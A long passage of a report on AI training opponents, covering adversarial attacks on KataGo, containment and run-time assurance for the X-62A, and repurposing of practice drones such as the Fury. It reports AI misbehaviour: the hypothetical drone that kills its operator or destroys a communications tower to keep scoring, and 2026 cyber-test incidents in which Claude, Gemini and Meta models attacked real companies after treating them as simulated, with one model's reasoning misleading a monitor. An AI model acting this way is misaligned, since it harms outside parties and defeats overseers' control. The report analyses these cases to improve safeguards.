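*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) measured the change over a shorter period, from 2015 to 2019. Before the first open-access program was released, professionals' moves lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, this gap shrank by about 30%. Players cannot use programs during professional matches, so they must have learned something they could apply alone. Younger players improved most.

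Neither study shows that playing against a program helped. A Go program can show the winning chances of every possible move, and Choi and colleagues describe its role as instruction rather than sparring. A program also graded the moves, so players who learned to choose the moves it rated highly would score better even if those moves were no harder for a person to answer. Choi and colleagues partly address this by linking better moves to more wins. An air force that wanted to copy these results might do better to build software that reviews a pilot's decisions than to build a stronger artificial opponent.

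### Ratings and testimony in military training

In his doctoral thesis, *Calculated Moves*, Armon Toubman studied whether software could automatically generate the behaviour of simulated enemy pilots. He explains that simulated opponents cost far less than real aircraft but lack variety, largely because there are too few models of how they should behave.

Toubman then tested the generated enemies with people. According to Militaire Spectator, a Dutch military journal, 16 pilots flew in teams of four in an F-16 simulator, sometimes against generated enemies and sometimes against handwritten ones. Five instructors watched recordings and answered a questionnaire. Toubman concluded that the generated enemies were at least as good as the handwritten ones.

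This result is useful to a training centre that wants more variety without having experts write every script. But the instructors rated how the enemies behaved, not what the pilots learned, and predictable handwritten scripts are a weak baseline.

Much of the case for opponents that adapt to their trainees rests on testimony, including the Chinese pilots' accounts of an AI system that learned to beat them. A military training expert told Gaessler and Piezunka that simulated enemies without AI follow simple routines, while those with AI coordinate and respond to soldiers as real enemies would. This makes better training plausible, but it is not evidence of how the soldiers performed afterwards. To show that adaptation helps, researchers would have to compare people who trained against an adaptive enemy with similar people who trained for the same time against a scripted one.

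### How practice can teach the wrong habits

An opponent's quirks can cause negative training even when trainees enjoy an exercise and their scores improve. Early chess computers always opened the same way as white, so people usually played white against them. Western players' moves then seem to have improved more in their games as white than as black, although the difference was not statistically significant. Similarly, a pilot who learns that a simulated enemy always turns left after firing could gain a skill that works only in that simulator.

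Trainees can learn to avoid good tactics if a simulated opponent has information that a real enemy would not. Gaessler and Piezunka note that conventional simulations often give enemies superior knowledge to compensate for their lack of intelligence. Suppose a decoy would fool a real enemy half the time. A simulated enemy that reads the trainees' true positions from the software will ignore the decoy every time. After enough failures, a sensible trainee will stop using decoys, and may not use them in a war, where they might have worked.

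Trainees can also rehearse too narrowly for one kind of enemy. Before Vietnam, the US Navy and Air Force prepared mainly for a war with the Soviet Union, in which fighters would shoot down slow bombers with missiles. Angevine blames this focus for many of their problems against agile MiGs. Missile tests reinforced the mistake because nearly all the targets were drones that did not manoeuvre. The tests predicted that the Sparrow would hit 71% of the time, but fewer than 9% of those fired from 1965 to 1968 scored a kill. Top Gun corrected for this by copying the MiGs, but that training could also have been too narrow if the enemy had used different aircraft or tactics.

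Finally, trainees can get used to an enemy that is too rational. The clearest evidence is the chess players' trouble with blunders, and the overly logical simulated Russia in the Arctic wargame raises the same concern for staff officers. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that AI opponents should occasionally make human-like mistakes, which a program such as Maia could supply.

### The attacks on KataGo

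An opponent can be stronger than any person and still have a weakness that an amateur would notice. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by looking ahead through many positions.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, much as AlphaStar's exploiters searched for weaknesses in the main agents. It could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but could not see the network's internal settings.

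Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new attacker, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often this estimate changed only one move before the capture.

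When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to be much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million positions, which would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

Yet human amateurs beat the attacker, even though the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats the amateurs. Elo ratings conceal this rock-paper-scissors relationship.

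People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the research team learned it from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional win almost every game.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting some of its practice games from positions with the attack already under way. This stopped the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues retrained it and it began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. The first was nine alternating rounds of attack and defence training. The second was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

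| Program under attack | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
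| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Same new ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates are not directly comparable because the attackers had different amounts of training and KataGo examined different numbers of positions. Some defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds of defence training, for example, KataGo almost always beat one new attacker when it could examine 4,096 positions. But in 2024, none of the three defences could reliably withstand newly trained attackers.

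Tseng and colleagues found that stopping a known attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They suspect that self-play partly causes the weakness, because a program that practises only against itself may never explore certain positions. Training against more varied opponents, as in AlphaStar's league, might help.

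A military opponent could have a similar weakness even if it beats every instructor who tests it. Instructors who see a sudden jump in trainees' scores should therefore check the recordings before concluding that the trainees have improved.

KataGo's weakness also matters for the Go research, because Shin and colleagues used KataGo to evaluate play. The weakness probably had little effect on their averages, since these traps seem to be rare in ordinary play, but even a superhuman program can give a wrong evaluation of a particular position with high confidence.

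### How to test what carries over

A sound trial would test trainees against an opponent they had never faced. Suppose one group raises its win rate against its training opponent from 40% to 80%, but wins 45% of the time against a new one. A second group reaches 60% against its own training opponent and 55% against the new one. The second group has learned more that it can use elsewhere, despite its lower training score.

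The KataGo experiments show why the new opponent must be unfamiliar. After nine rounds of defence training, KataGo could beat all the attackers it had practised against, and only newly trained attackers revealed how vulnerable it still was. When people are tested, a separate team should build the opponents, using different tactics and software from those in training. Some opponents should be human, because a second program might share the first one's quirks. A cyber exercise could likewise test defenders against an intruder whose methods they had not practised against.

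Researchers should randomly assign trainees to scripted, adaptive or human opponents, with equal practice time and equally good debriefing. Otherwise, as with Top Gun, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the opponent. Assessors should not know how each person trained. They should also record whether trainees spotted deception, exploited mistakes and changed a failing plan, since trainees can win often despite bad habits.

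To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in win rate from 50% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, such a trial would need about 385 independent fights per group. To detect a gain as small as the one from chess computers, it would need nearly 16,000 per group. Repeated fights by the same pilot are not fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher. A single squadron could detect only a large benefit, but several training centres could pool their results if they used the same test opponents. Repeating the test about three months later, with another unfamiliar opponent, would show how much of the skill remains.

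## What keeps a training opponent inside the exercise?

Even an artificial opponent that teaches well can be unsafe if its actions can affect anything real. Soldiers who play the enemy know that the battle is pretend and will usually stop when somebody is about to get hurt. A program will stop only if someone has designed it to, so the people who run the exercise need limits that work regardless of what the program does.

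### Five layers of containment

| Layer | What it stops | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated world with no outside connection | Effects on real people, vehicles or computers | Somebody leaves a connection open |
| A restricted set of actions | Anything the designers left off the list | A permitted action has an effect nobody expected |
| A policy frozen before use | Changes in the policy after testing | The policy meets a situation that the tests left out |
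| Independent safety software | Commands that would cross a measurable limit, such as a minimum height | The limit is wrong, or the software can't measure what matters |
| A person with authority to stop play | Harm that this person notices in time | Events move too fast, or nobody is watching |

This table omits limits on reaction time and aim, which game developers use to make a contest fair, because an opponent with human reflexes can still do damage outside the exercise.

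The design of a training opponent often limits the actions it can take. Gran Turismo Sophy can only steer, accelerate and brake, so no flaw in its training could make it delete a file. The language models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises chose from a list of 30 options. The AI that played Russia in the Arctic wargame had far more freedom because it wrote its own moves, but those moves were only text for a gamemaster to read. If a designer gave the same model an email account to make it a more realistic enemy, it could take real actions by sending emails.

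Freezing a policy ensures that trainees meet the version that somebody tested, but the opponent won't necessarily do the same thing every time. A frozen language model still responds to everything that has happened so far in the game, so after several hours it may be in a situation no tester thought of.

### Why a game bot does so little harm

When a character in a shooting game fires, the program changes a few numbers, such as the ammunition left and the victim's health. This is the main reason developers can let their opponents misbehave. Sophy's deliberate crashes damaged no real cars, and when OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents forced ramps out of their arena, both the ramps and the walls were simulated.

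A game bot is safe mainly because it has nothing real to act on. As long as it can only make moves in the game, this protection doesn't depend on its reward, its intelligence or how well it understands its situation.

Simulation gives developers little reason to teach a bot caution. Heron Systems' agent could pass within 100 feet of its enemy in the AlphaDogfight Trials because a collision would not have damaged any real aircraft. Anyone who connects such a policy to a real vehicle has to add safeguards separately.

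### The X-62A leaves the simulator

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme had learning programs fly the X-62A (VISTA), a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force had modified to run experimental flight software. Although the programme was not building an opponent for trainees, an air force that wanted a learning program to fly a real aggressor jet would face the same hazards.

In the first flights, AI agents flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, against simulated opponents. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, in which DARPA's agents practised dogfighting and the laboratory's own agents fought at longer range. Because the opponents were simulated, the aircraft couldn't have collided with them, though it could still have hit the ground or left its airspace.

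DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the X-62A's flights in September 2023 as the first in which AI fought a human-piloted F-16 at close range. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

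The number of flights is uncertain. Kohler gives a total of 21, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* says the team flew 21 missions before the dogfights began.

Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch off the AI, but never had to. They would have had very little time to do so in a nose-to-nose pass. If 1,200 miles per hour (1,760 feet per second) was the two jets' closing speed, they would have met in 1.1 seconds from 2,000 feet apart on a collision course. A pilot who took half a second to notice the danger and react would have had about 0.6 seconds left to turn away.

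The aircraft therefore needed protection that acted before a person could. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), a safety study for a proposed formation-flying test, explains how the X-62A provides some of this protection. The aircraft's control system keeps experiments inside a smaller range of flight conditions than a normal F-16 can handle, which leaves the safety pilot some room to recover. If the experimental software crosses certain limits, automatic "safety trips" turn it off and the jet handles like an ordinary F-16 again.

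These trips don't depend on the AI, so engineers could change the AI quickly. An official told AFRL that the team could fly an agent, update it with the new flight data and fly it again within hours. The Flying article *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes daily retraining in which engineers updated the software overnight for a flight the next morning. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the test pilot school, told The Debrief that the aircraft's safety features had let the team take "elevated technical risk".

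I think using a new agent every day would usually be a bad tradeoff for a training opponent. Test pilots expect an unfamiliar agent each morning, but a squadron of trainees would be safer with a policy that had been frozen and tested beforehand, in addition to the safety trips.

### Building in the training rules

A trained AI pilot follows only the rules its designers include, and simulators leave out a lot. DARPA's agents consistently beat people in simulation, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, those simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added such rules before the first flight.

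The team also had to add the rules that human pilots follow in practice fights. In a statement quoted by *Flying*, DARPA says it trained and tested agents to meet requirements that included combat training rules, weapons engagement zones, "clear avenues of fire" and avoiding the ground and other aircraft. A clear avenue of fire means that nothing friendly is in the way, a rule that was missing from the program that shot through its own comrade in *Tactical Troops*.

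DARPA reports that the agents never broke the training rules in flight. Heron's agent would have broken them constantly with its head-on attacks. The engineers must therefore have trained the later agents not to attack head-on, blocked such attacks with other software, or both. DARPA's public descriptions don't make clear how much each method contributed.

An agent trained with penalties may still break a rule if doing so wins more points than it loses. Safety software outside the agent removes that incentive because it changes the agent's commands directly.

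Hobbs and colleagues call such software run time assurance. It sits between the AI and the aircraft, and their version solves a small problem at every moment: find the command closest to the one the AI asked for that still keeps the aircraft safe. In symbols, it picks the command *u* that makes

‖*u* − *u*_AI‖²

as small as possible, where *u*_AI is the AI's command. For each safety limit, the chosen command must also satisfy a condition whose simplest form is:

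d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here *h* is the remaining safety margin, such as the height above a minimum altitude, and *α* sets how cautiously the aircraft approaches the limit.

Suppose *α* is 0.1 per second. The aircraft may descend at up to 200 feet per second when it is 2,000 feet above the minimum, up to 50 when it is 500 feet above, and not at all when it reaches the minimum. If the AI commands a descent of 30 feet per second with 500 feet left, the software passes the command on unchanged. If the AI commands 120, the software reduces it to 50.

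A real jet can't change its rate of descent instantly, so a position can be safe now and still leave no way to avoid an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is at the minimum permitted distance from its leader but approaching too fast to stop in time. The software has to treat that position as already unsafe.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps a recovery manoeuvre ready, such as a return to level flight. The software continually predicts the aircraft's path if it started the recovery now, and finds the smallest safety margin along that path. While that margin is large, the pilot has full control. As it shrinks, the software blends in more of the recovery manoeuvre, until at the limit the manoeuvre entirely replaces the pilot's command.

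Software on the X-62A enforced limits on altitude, the forces on the aircraft and where it could fly. It was tested in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and the software prevented it every time.

These results are encouraging, but a person was flying, and a learning agent might issue combinations of commands that a test pilot wouldn't try. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related filter that supervised a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The filter kept the aircraft within its limits after some tuning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

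The software that keeps a training opponent within its limits can enforce only what it can measure. To enforce an altitude limit, it needs one reliable altitude reading. To keep a line of fire clear, it needs the position of every friendly aircraft, and if one is missing from its data, it will approve a shot even when that aircraft is in the way.

### What can 21 quiet flights show?

A record without interventions is reassuring, but 21 flights are too few to show that interventions would be rare. Suppose pilots need to step in on a fraction *p* of flights, and each flight is independent of the others. The chance of getting through *n* flights without an intervention is:

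(1 − *p*)^*n*

If pilots had to step in once every 20 flights on average, they would still get through 21 flights without doing so about 34% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.13

So the record is consistent with an intervention rate as high as 13% of flights. To bring that limit below 1%, the team would need 299 flights without an intervention, and to bring it below 0.1%, almost 3,000.

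This calculation overstates the evidence by treating the 21 flights as tests of a single system. The engineers kept retraining the AI, and pilots switched between different agents, so no single version flew all 21. But a flight could include several fights, so counting only flights slightly understates the evidence.

A pilot's decision to intervene is also a narrow measure. The official release states that pilots never used the safety switch in the dogfights, but doesn't report how often the automatic trips turned off the AI. Officials also kept the results of the fights secret, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. An agent that kept its distance might have had an equally clean record, as Petty's robot did when it survived by standing still. The close approaches suggest that the X-62A's agents did more than keep their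 distance, but outsiders can't tell how much the safety rules limited their fighting ability.

The conditions were also easier than those in a war or a large exercise. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries. An aggressor jet in a large exercise would meet trainees who make mistakes and do things nobody briefed.

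More flights alone won't establish that a learning pilot is safe. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that conventional testing of an autonomous control system could take hundreds of billions of hours, so they want independent software that engineers can check separately. Valpiani told Breaking Defense that there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The flights do show that a team can put a learning pilot in a real dogfight, with several layers of protection around it, and have everyone return safely.

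### The drone that killed nobody

A few months before the dogfights, newspapers around the world reported that an Air Force drone had attacked its operator in a simulation. The story came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the service's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023.

In Hamilton's account, the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each attack. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. After the designers taught it that killing the operator would lose points, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send the refusals.

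The story was a thought experiment from outside the military and never happened, even in a simulation. The Air Force denied running such a test, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

The plausible part is the arithmetic. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator approves attacks on six of them. An obedient drone scores 60, while one that kills the operator and destroys every site scores 100. A 30-point penalty for killing the operator doesn't help, because the drone still scores 70. A 50-point penalty lowers that score to 50, but the drone can still score 100 by destroying the tower instead.

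For an agent to learn this, however, the designers would have to make the odd choices of including the operator and the tower in the simulation as things the drone could attack, letting it fire without permission, and rewarding it for attacks the operator had forbidden. A simple change to the permitted actions solves the problem. If the weapon can't fire until the operator approves, the drone scores at most 60 by cooperating and gains nothing by killing the operator or cutting the link.

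The story is therefore poor evidence of what military AI has done, but it illustrates well why a person's authority to stop play should not depend on the opponent obeying. The X-62A's safety pilots, for example, could disconnect the AI with a switch.

### Cyber ranges use real actions

A cyber range is a network of computers set aside for practising attack and defence. A missile in a flight simulator can't hurt anyone, but an intruder on a cyber range uses the same commands that would work against a hospital or a bank. The exercise is harmless only because those commands can't reach computers outside the range.

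In 2026, several AI developers ran into failures when they tested their models' capabilities on ranges that were not properly closed. These failures matter for training too, because a program that plays the intruder for trainee defenders would work in the same kind of network.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems. The tests gave each model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve hidden information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

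Meta and Google had the same problem with the same testing company, Irregular. In an August 2026 CNN report, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold writes that Meta's Muse Spark model entered another company's systems after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Irregular said the same fault had affected Anthropic's tests and stressed that the model had not broken out of a closed environment.

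Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May during a security test. CNA described it as the first known case of its kind for Google (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). The test's fictional target had the same name as a real business (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google said the incidents caused no damage and did not regard them as misalignment (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

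The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | Test runs involved | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Treated outside systems as part of the exercise, but tried eight times to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised a real company, assumed that it was a permitted target and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation and continued |
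| Anthropic's internal research model | 1 | Decided at first that it was in a copy of the internet, then realised that its target was real and stopped |
| Google's Gemini | 3 | Stopped after determining that the companies were real |

A model that stopped an attack once might not stop again. When Anthropic reran its research model from the point where it had stopped, the model continued the attack most of the time, so its original decision may have been partly luck. Google's public statement doesn't mention a similar test, so it's hard to know how reliably Gemini would stop.

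### Why "this is a simulation" is not a barrier

An instruction that describes a model's environment does not change that environment. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the connection stayed open. The instruction also gave Claude a reason to mistake real systems for part of the game, since without internet access it could not have reached anything outside it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, leaned towards this explanation. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models arguably had good reason to believe what they had been told. By September, Anthropic had changed its view and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had pursued the task recklessly.

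The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5, which released harmful software during an exercise that 15 real systems ran. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same computer output without the earlier part of the exercise, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic then reran the exercise with clearer signs that the setting was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might cause harm, but it behaved in much the same way unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

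A false label explains only part of what happened, because a model that simply believed the label should have changed its behavior as evidence against the label grew.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the test and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Whenever a model did so, it had expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake, which was correct. These percentages are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because another AI was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

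A training opponent operates in simulations, where it is correct to assume that nobody will get hurt. Anthropic suspects that training in simulated settings may bias models towards thinking they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. A language model that has played the enemy in hundreds of harmless exercises might therefore assume that nobody will get hurt even when an exercise is accidentally connected to something real.

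This is in tension with inoculation prompting, which uses this kind of label to keep bad behaviour from spreading. The label may still be worth using for that purpose, but it affects what the model learns, so trainers need something else to limit what the model can reach.

### Layers that fail together

Several safeguards protect an exercise well only if they don't all depend on the same assumption. Suppose each of three safeguards fails in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together about once in a million runs. If all three rely on an assumption that is wrong in one run out of 100, they will fail together 10,000 times as often.

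Something like this happened in the cyber tests. The staff thought the range was closed, so they ran the models without the public versions' safeguards, because those would have interfered with measuring the models' abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. It also says the incidents could have been prevented or made less likely by checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran.

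Responsibility for the outer layer was unclear as well. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so their expectations differed. In a military exercise, exercise control would normally decide these. A cyber exercise that brings in an outside company's AI needs one named person to check that the network is closed.

The simplest fix is for a technician to check from inside the range, before the opponent starts, that nothing outside responds. The scenario's writers can also avoid accidentally using a real company's domain name by choosing names with endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that no organisation can register names under them.

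A clear list of permitted targets would also help. None of the four Claude prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise. In reruns, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation. The list should be in the instructions, but the network should also enforce it, because Mythos 5 ignored much stronger evidence than a sentence in a prompt.

Monitoring software needs to judge an opponent's actions independently of its explanations for them. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. The X-62A's safety trips follow the same principle, responding to what the aircraft is doing.

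Closing the network is not always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions. Trainers may want the same realism, for example so that a simulated intruder can look up public information about its target. They could instead provide a saved copy of the relevant pages, which would be less realistic but wouldn't let the intruder reach the rest of the internet.

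Trainers could also choose a model that gives up more readily, but this may make it a less determined opponent. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks, rewarding it for accepting failure. Employees found a version without this training much more usable, and the company released that one. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake, and has found that more training on impossible tasks reduces the biased reasoning it saw in the incidents.

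Someone able to stop the run would have helped in most of these cases, but only if they had been watching. Each Claude run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. The earliest took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic has since added monitors that automatically stop a test when a model probes the edge of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

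## How do training opponents become weapons?

Closed networks and safety trips can keep an opponent inside an exercise, but they don't stop its owners from later using the same aircraft, program or records for something else. Four things can pass from training into fighting or planning: a vehicle, the agent that controls it, the method that produced the agent, and knowledge of how people attack and defend. Some need much more conversion than others. A practice jet needs weapons before it can shoot anything down, while a tool that imitates a hacker on a practice network can attack a real network unchanged.

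Some programmes set out to build a weapon from the start and used practice fights as a stage of development. Counting these programmes as cases of repurposing would overstate how many weapons began as training opponents.

### A practice enemy called Fury

The Fury is the clearest case of a training opponent that became a weapon. In the late 2010s its designer, a small North Carolina company called Blue Force Technologies, first proposed Grackle, an uncrewed jet that would fly low and gather intelligence. The Air Force had no formal requirement for one. According to The War Zone's *The Rise Of Fury*, someone at the briefing took the company's people aside and asked whether they had looked at fast aircraft that could play the enemy.

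By Blue Force's figures, the Air Force alone needed about 100,000 practice-enemy sorties a year. Contractors flew many of them in old jets that could not imitate a modern stealth fighter. Squadrons' own pilots flew others and learned little from doing so. Blue Force aimed to fly its drone for under $5,000 an hour, compared with about $36,000 for an F-35A. The drone would carry enough fuel for two 40-minute fights with time to reset in between, while a typical contractor flight gave trainees one 20-minute fight.

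The company reworked the design and eventually named it Fury. In March 2022 an Air Force technology office selected it for funding that started at $9 million and could rise to $50 million. The Air Force Research Laboratory added a contract under Bandit, a project to develop an uncrewed practice enemy.

Bandit's manager wanted an aircraft that looked like an advanced enemy fighter and had similar capabilities, so the Fury needed much of what a real fighter needs. Its designers planned for it to reach 50,000 feet and about 95% of the speed of sound, and to withstand nine times the force of gravity in short turns. It could carry 400 pounds of equipment inside, such as radar, infrared sensors or jammers. One operator on the ground would load manoeuvres beforehand, then supervise four to eight drones as they carried them out.

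Unlike a game character, a practice jet needs real physical abilities to look dangerous to an F-35's pilot and on its sensors, so a realistic one is already partway to being a combat jet. The Fury still lacked weapons and the software to use them alongside crewed fighters.

Both the company and the Air Force saw this early. In 2022, when Bandit's official purpose was still training, Blue Force displayed artwork of a version with air-to-air missiles under its wings. That October, Air Combat Command, which runs most of the service's fighters, told The War Zone that uncrewed practice enemies could be a "foundational building block" for prototypes of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

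Anduril, a defence company that had focused on AI software and smaller drones, bought Blue Force in September 2023. By then the Air Force was planning to buy at least 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Anduril presented the Fury as suitable for many missions, including playing the enemy. The Air Force later chose it for the programme as the YFQ-44A, which first flew in October 2025.

Progress was quick after that. In June 2026, the Air Force awarded production contracts for the Fury and a rival aircraft, months ahead of schedule (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). In July, a Fury fired a missile without a live warhead at a virtual target (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). Anduril's Ohio factory finished its first Fury later that month (Stassis, 2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for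 US CCA program*). In September, the Air Force said it intended to have at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*).

The same month, Anduril released pictures of the Fury carrying guided bombs and rocket pods. D'Urso (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury Expands Its Weapons Options With Air-to-Ground Munitions*, calls these fit checks, which show that the weapons fit on the aircraft but not that a Fury has dropped or fired them. The pictures suggest that Anduril wants to sell the Fury for ground attack as well as air combat.

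The Air Force chose the Fury for combat before it had ever flown, so it had never served as a training opponent. Anduril acquired a design, about 90 employees, two facilities and the results of early tests, including a ground test of part of the propulsion system. In another test, in May 2023, the Fury's control station sent commands to the X-62A, which turned as the Fury would have.

The Air Force separately buys the software that will fly the Fury in combat, so an airframe from a training project can carry an agent that has nothing to do with training.

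### Agents meant for combat from the start

DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to prepare for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which aimed at autonomous air combat from the start. The agents that fought in the trials and flew the X-62A were therefore not repurposed when they later moved towards combat aircraft. They did resemble training opponents, since they fought practice battles against people, who might have learned something from them.

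Four days after Heron Systems won the trials, its vice president of research, Brett Darcey, told Janes that the company wanted its algorithms on military drones. Heron hoped for a more direct role in Skyborg, an Air Force effort to develop autonomous drones cheap enough to risk in battle. It already had a minor Skyborg subcontract through the Johns Hopkins laboratory that had built the arena for the trials. In 2021 Shield AI, which makes software for autonomous aircraft, bought Heron.

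DARPA itself moved from the X-62A to ordinary F-16s. Several ACE contractors built a kit that lets the pilot of a standard F-16 use a switch to hand control to an AI agent and take it back. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an F-16 with this kit had begun flying under AI control at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and that these jets would be used in a successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR).

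AIR is supposed to close one of the largest gaps between earlier contests and war. Brigadier General James Valpiani managed the programme until July and had earlier commanded the test pilot school that flew the X-62A. He told Aerospace America that agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information and fought with simulated inputs instead of live sensors. The new agents have to work with the same sensors and communications as other F-16s, so they will know only what a human pilot in the same position could know.

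The planned flights follow roughly the course of a human pilot's training:

1. The agents show that they can handle basic flight.
2. They practise dogfighting.
3. They fight one opponent at growing distances, eventually beyond the range at which a person could see it.
4. They fight in pairs, which means coordinating with another aircraft and sharing out targets.
5. They fight four against four, which takes a new human pilot perhaps one or two years to master.

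At some point they will also face electronic warfare and simulated missiles. DARPA plans to pass its agents to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme when AIR ends. DARPA's investment in AIR is more than $132 million, according to budget documents.

DARPA declined to tell Aerospace America which contractors developed the agents, so outsiders can't trace Heron's winning program into AIR. DARPA does describe a link through the kit and the experience of flying the X-62A. There was probably less continuity than if the 2020 agent itself had moved from simulator to test jet to combat drone, improving all the way.

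Training opponents did help to build these agents, but the trainees were programs. The Johns Hopkins laboratory provided a ladder of practice opponents for Heron and its rivals to beat. Better practice opponents for software can therefore speed up the development of combat agents even if no human pilot trains against them.

Agents built as weapons may also improve training. An agent that has to find its enemy with an ordinary radar would give trainees a reason to practise hiding and deception. An air force that had already paid for such agents as weapons would have a good reason to use them as aggressors too.

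### From poker to a Marine Corps tournament

The poker program Libratus took a third path. Its method of calculating strategies later reached the military, though the program itself was neither a weapon nor a trainer for soldiers. Tuomas Sandholm, one of its creators, told Communications of the ACM that Libratus was designed to help people in any strategic situation where they lack complete information. He hoped to apply it to more serious subjects than poker.

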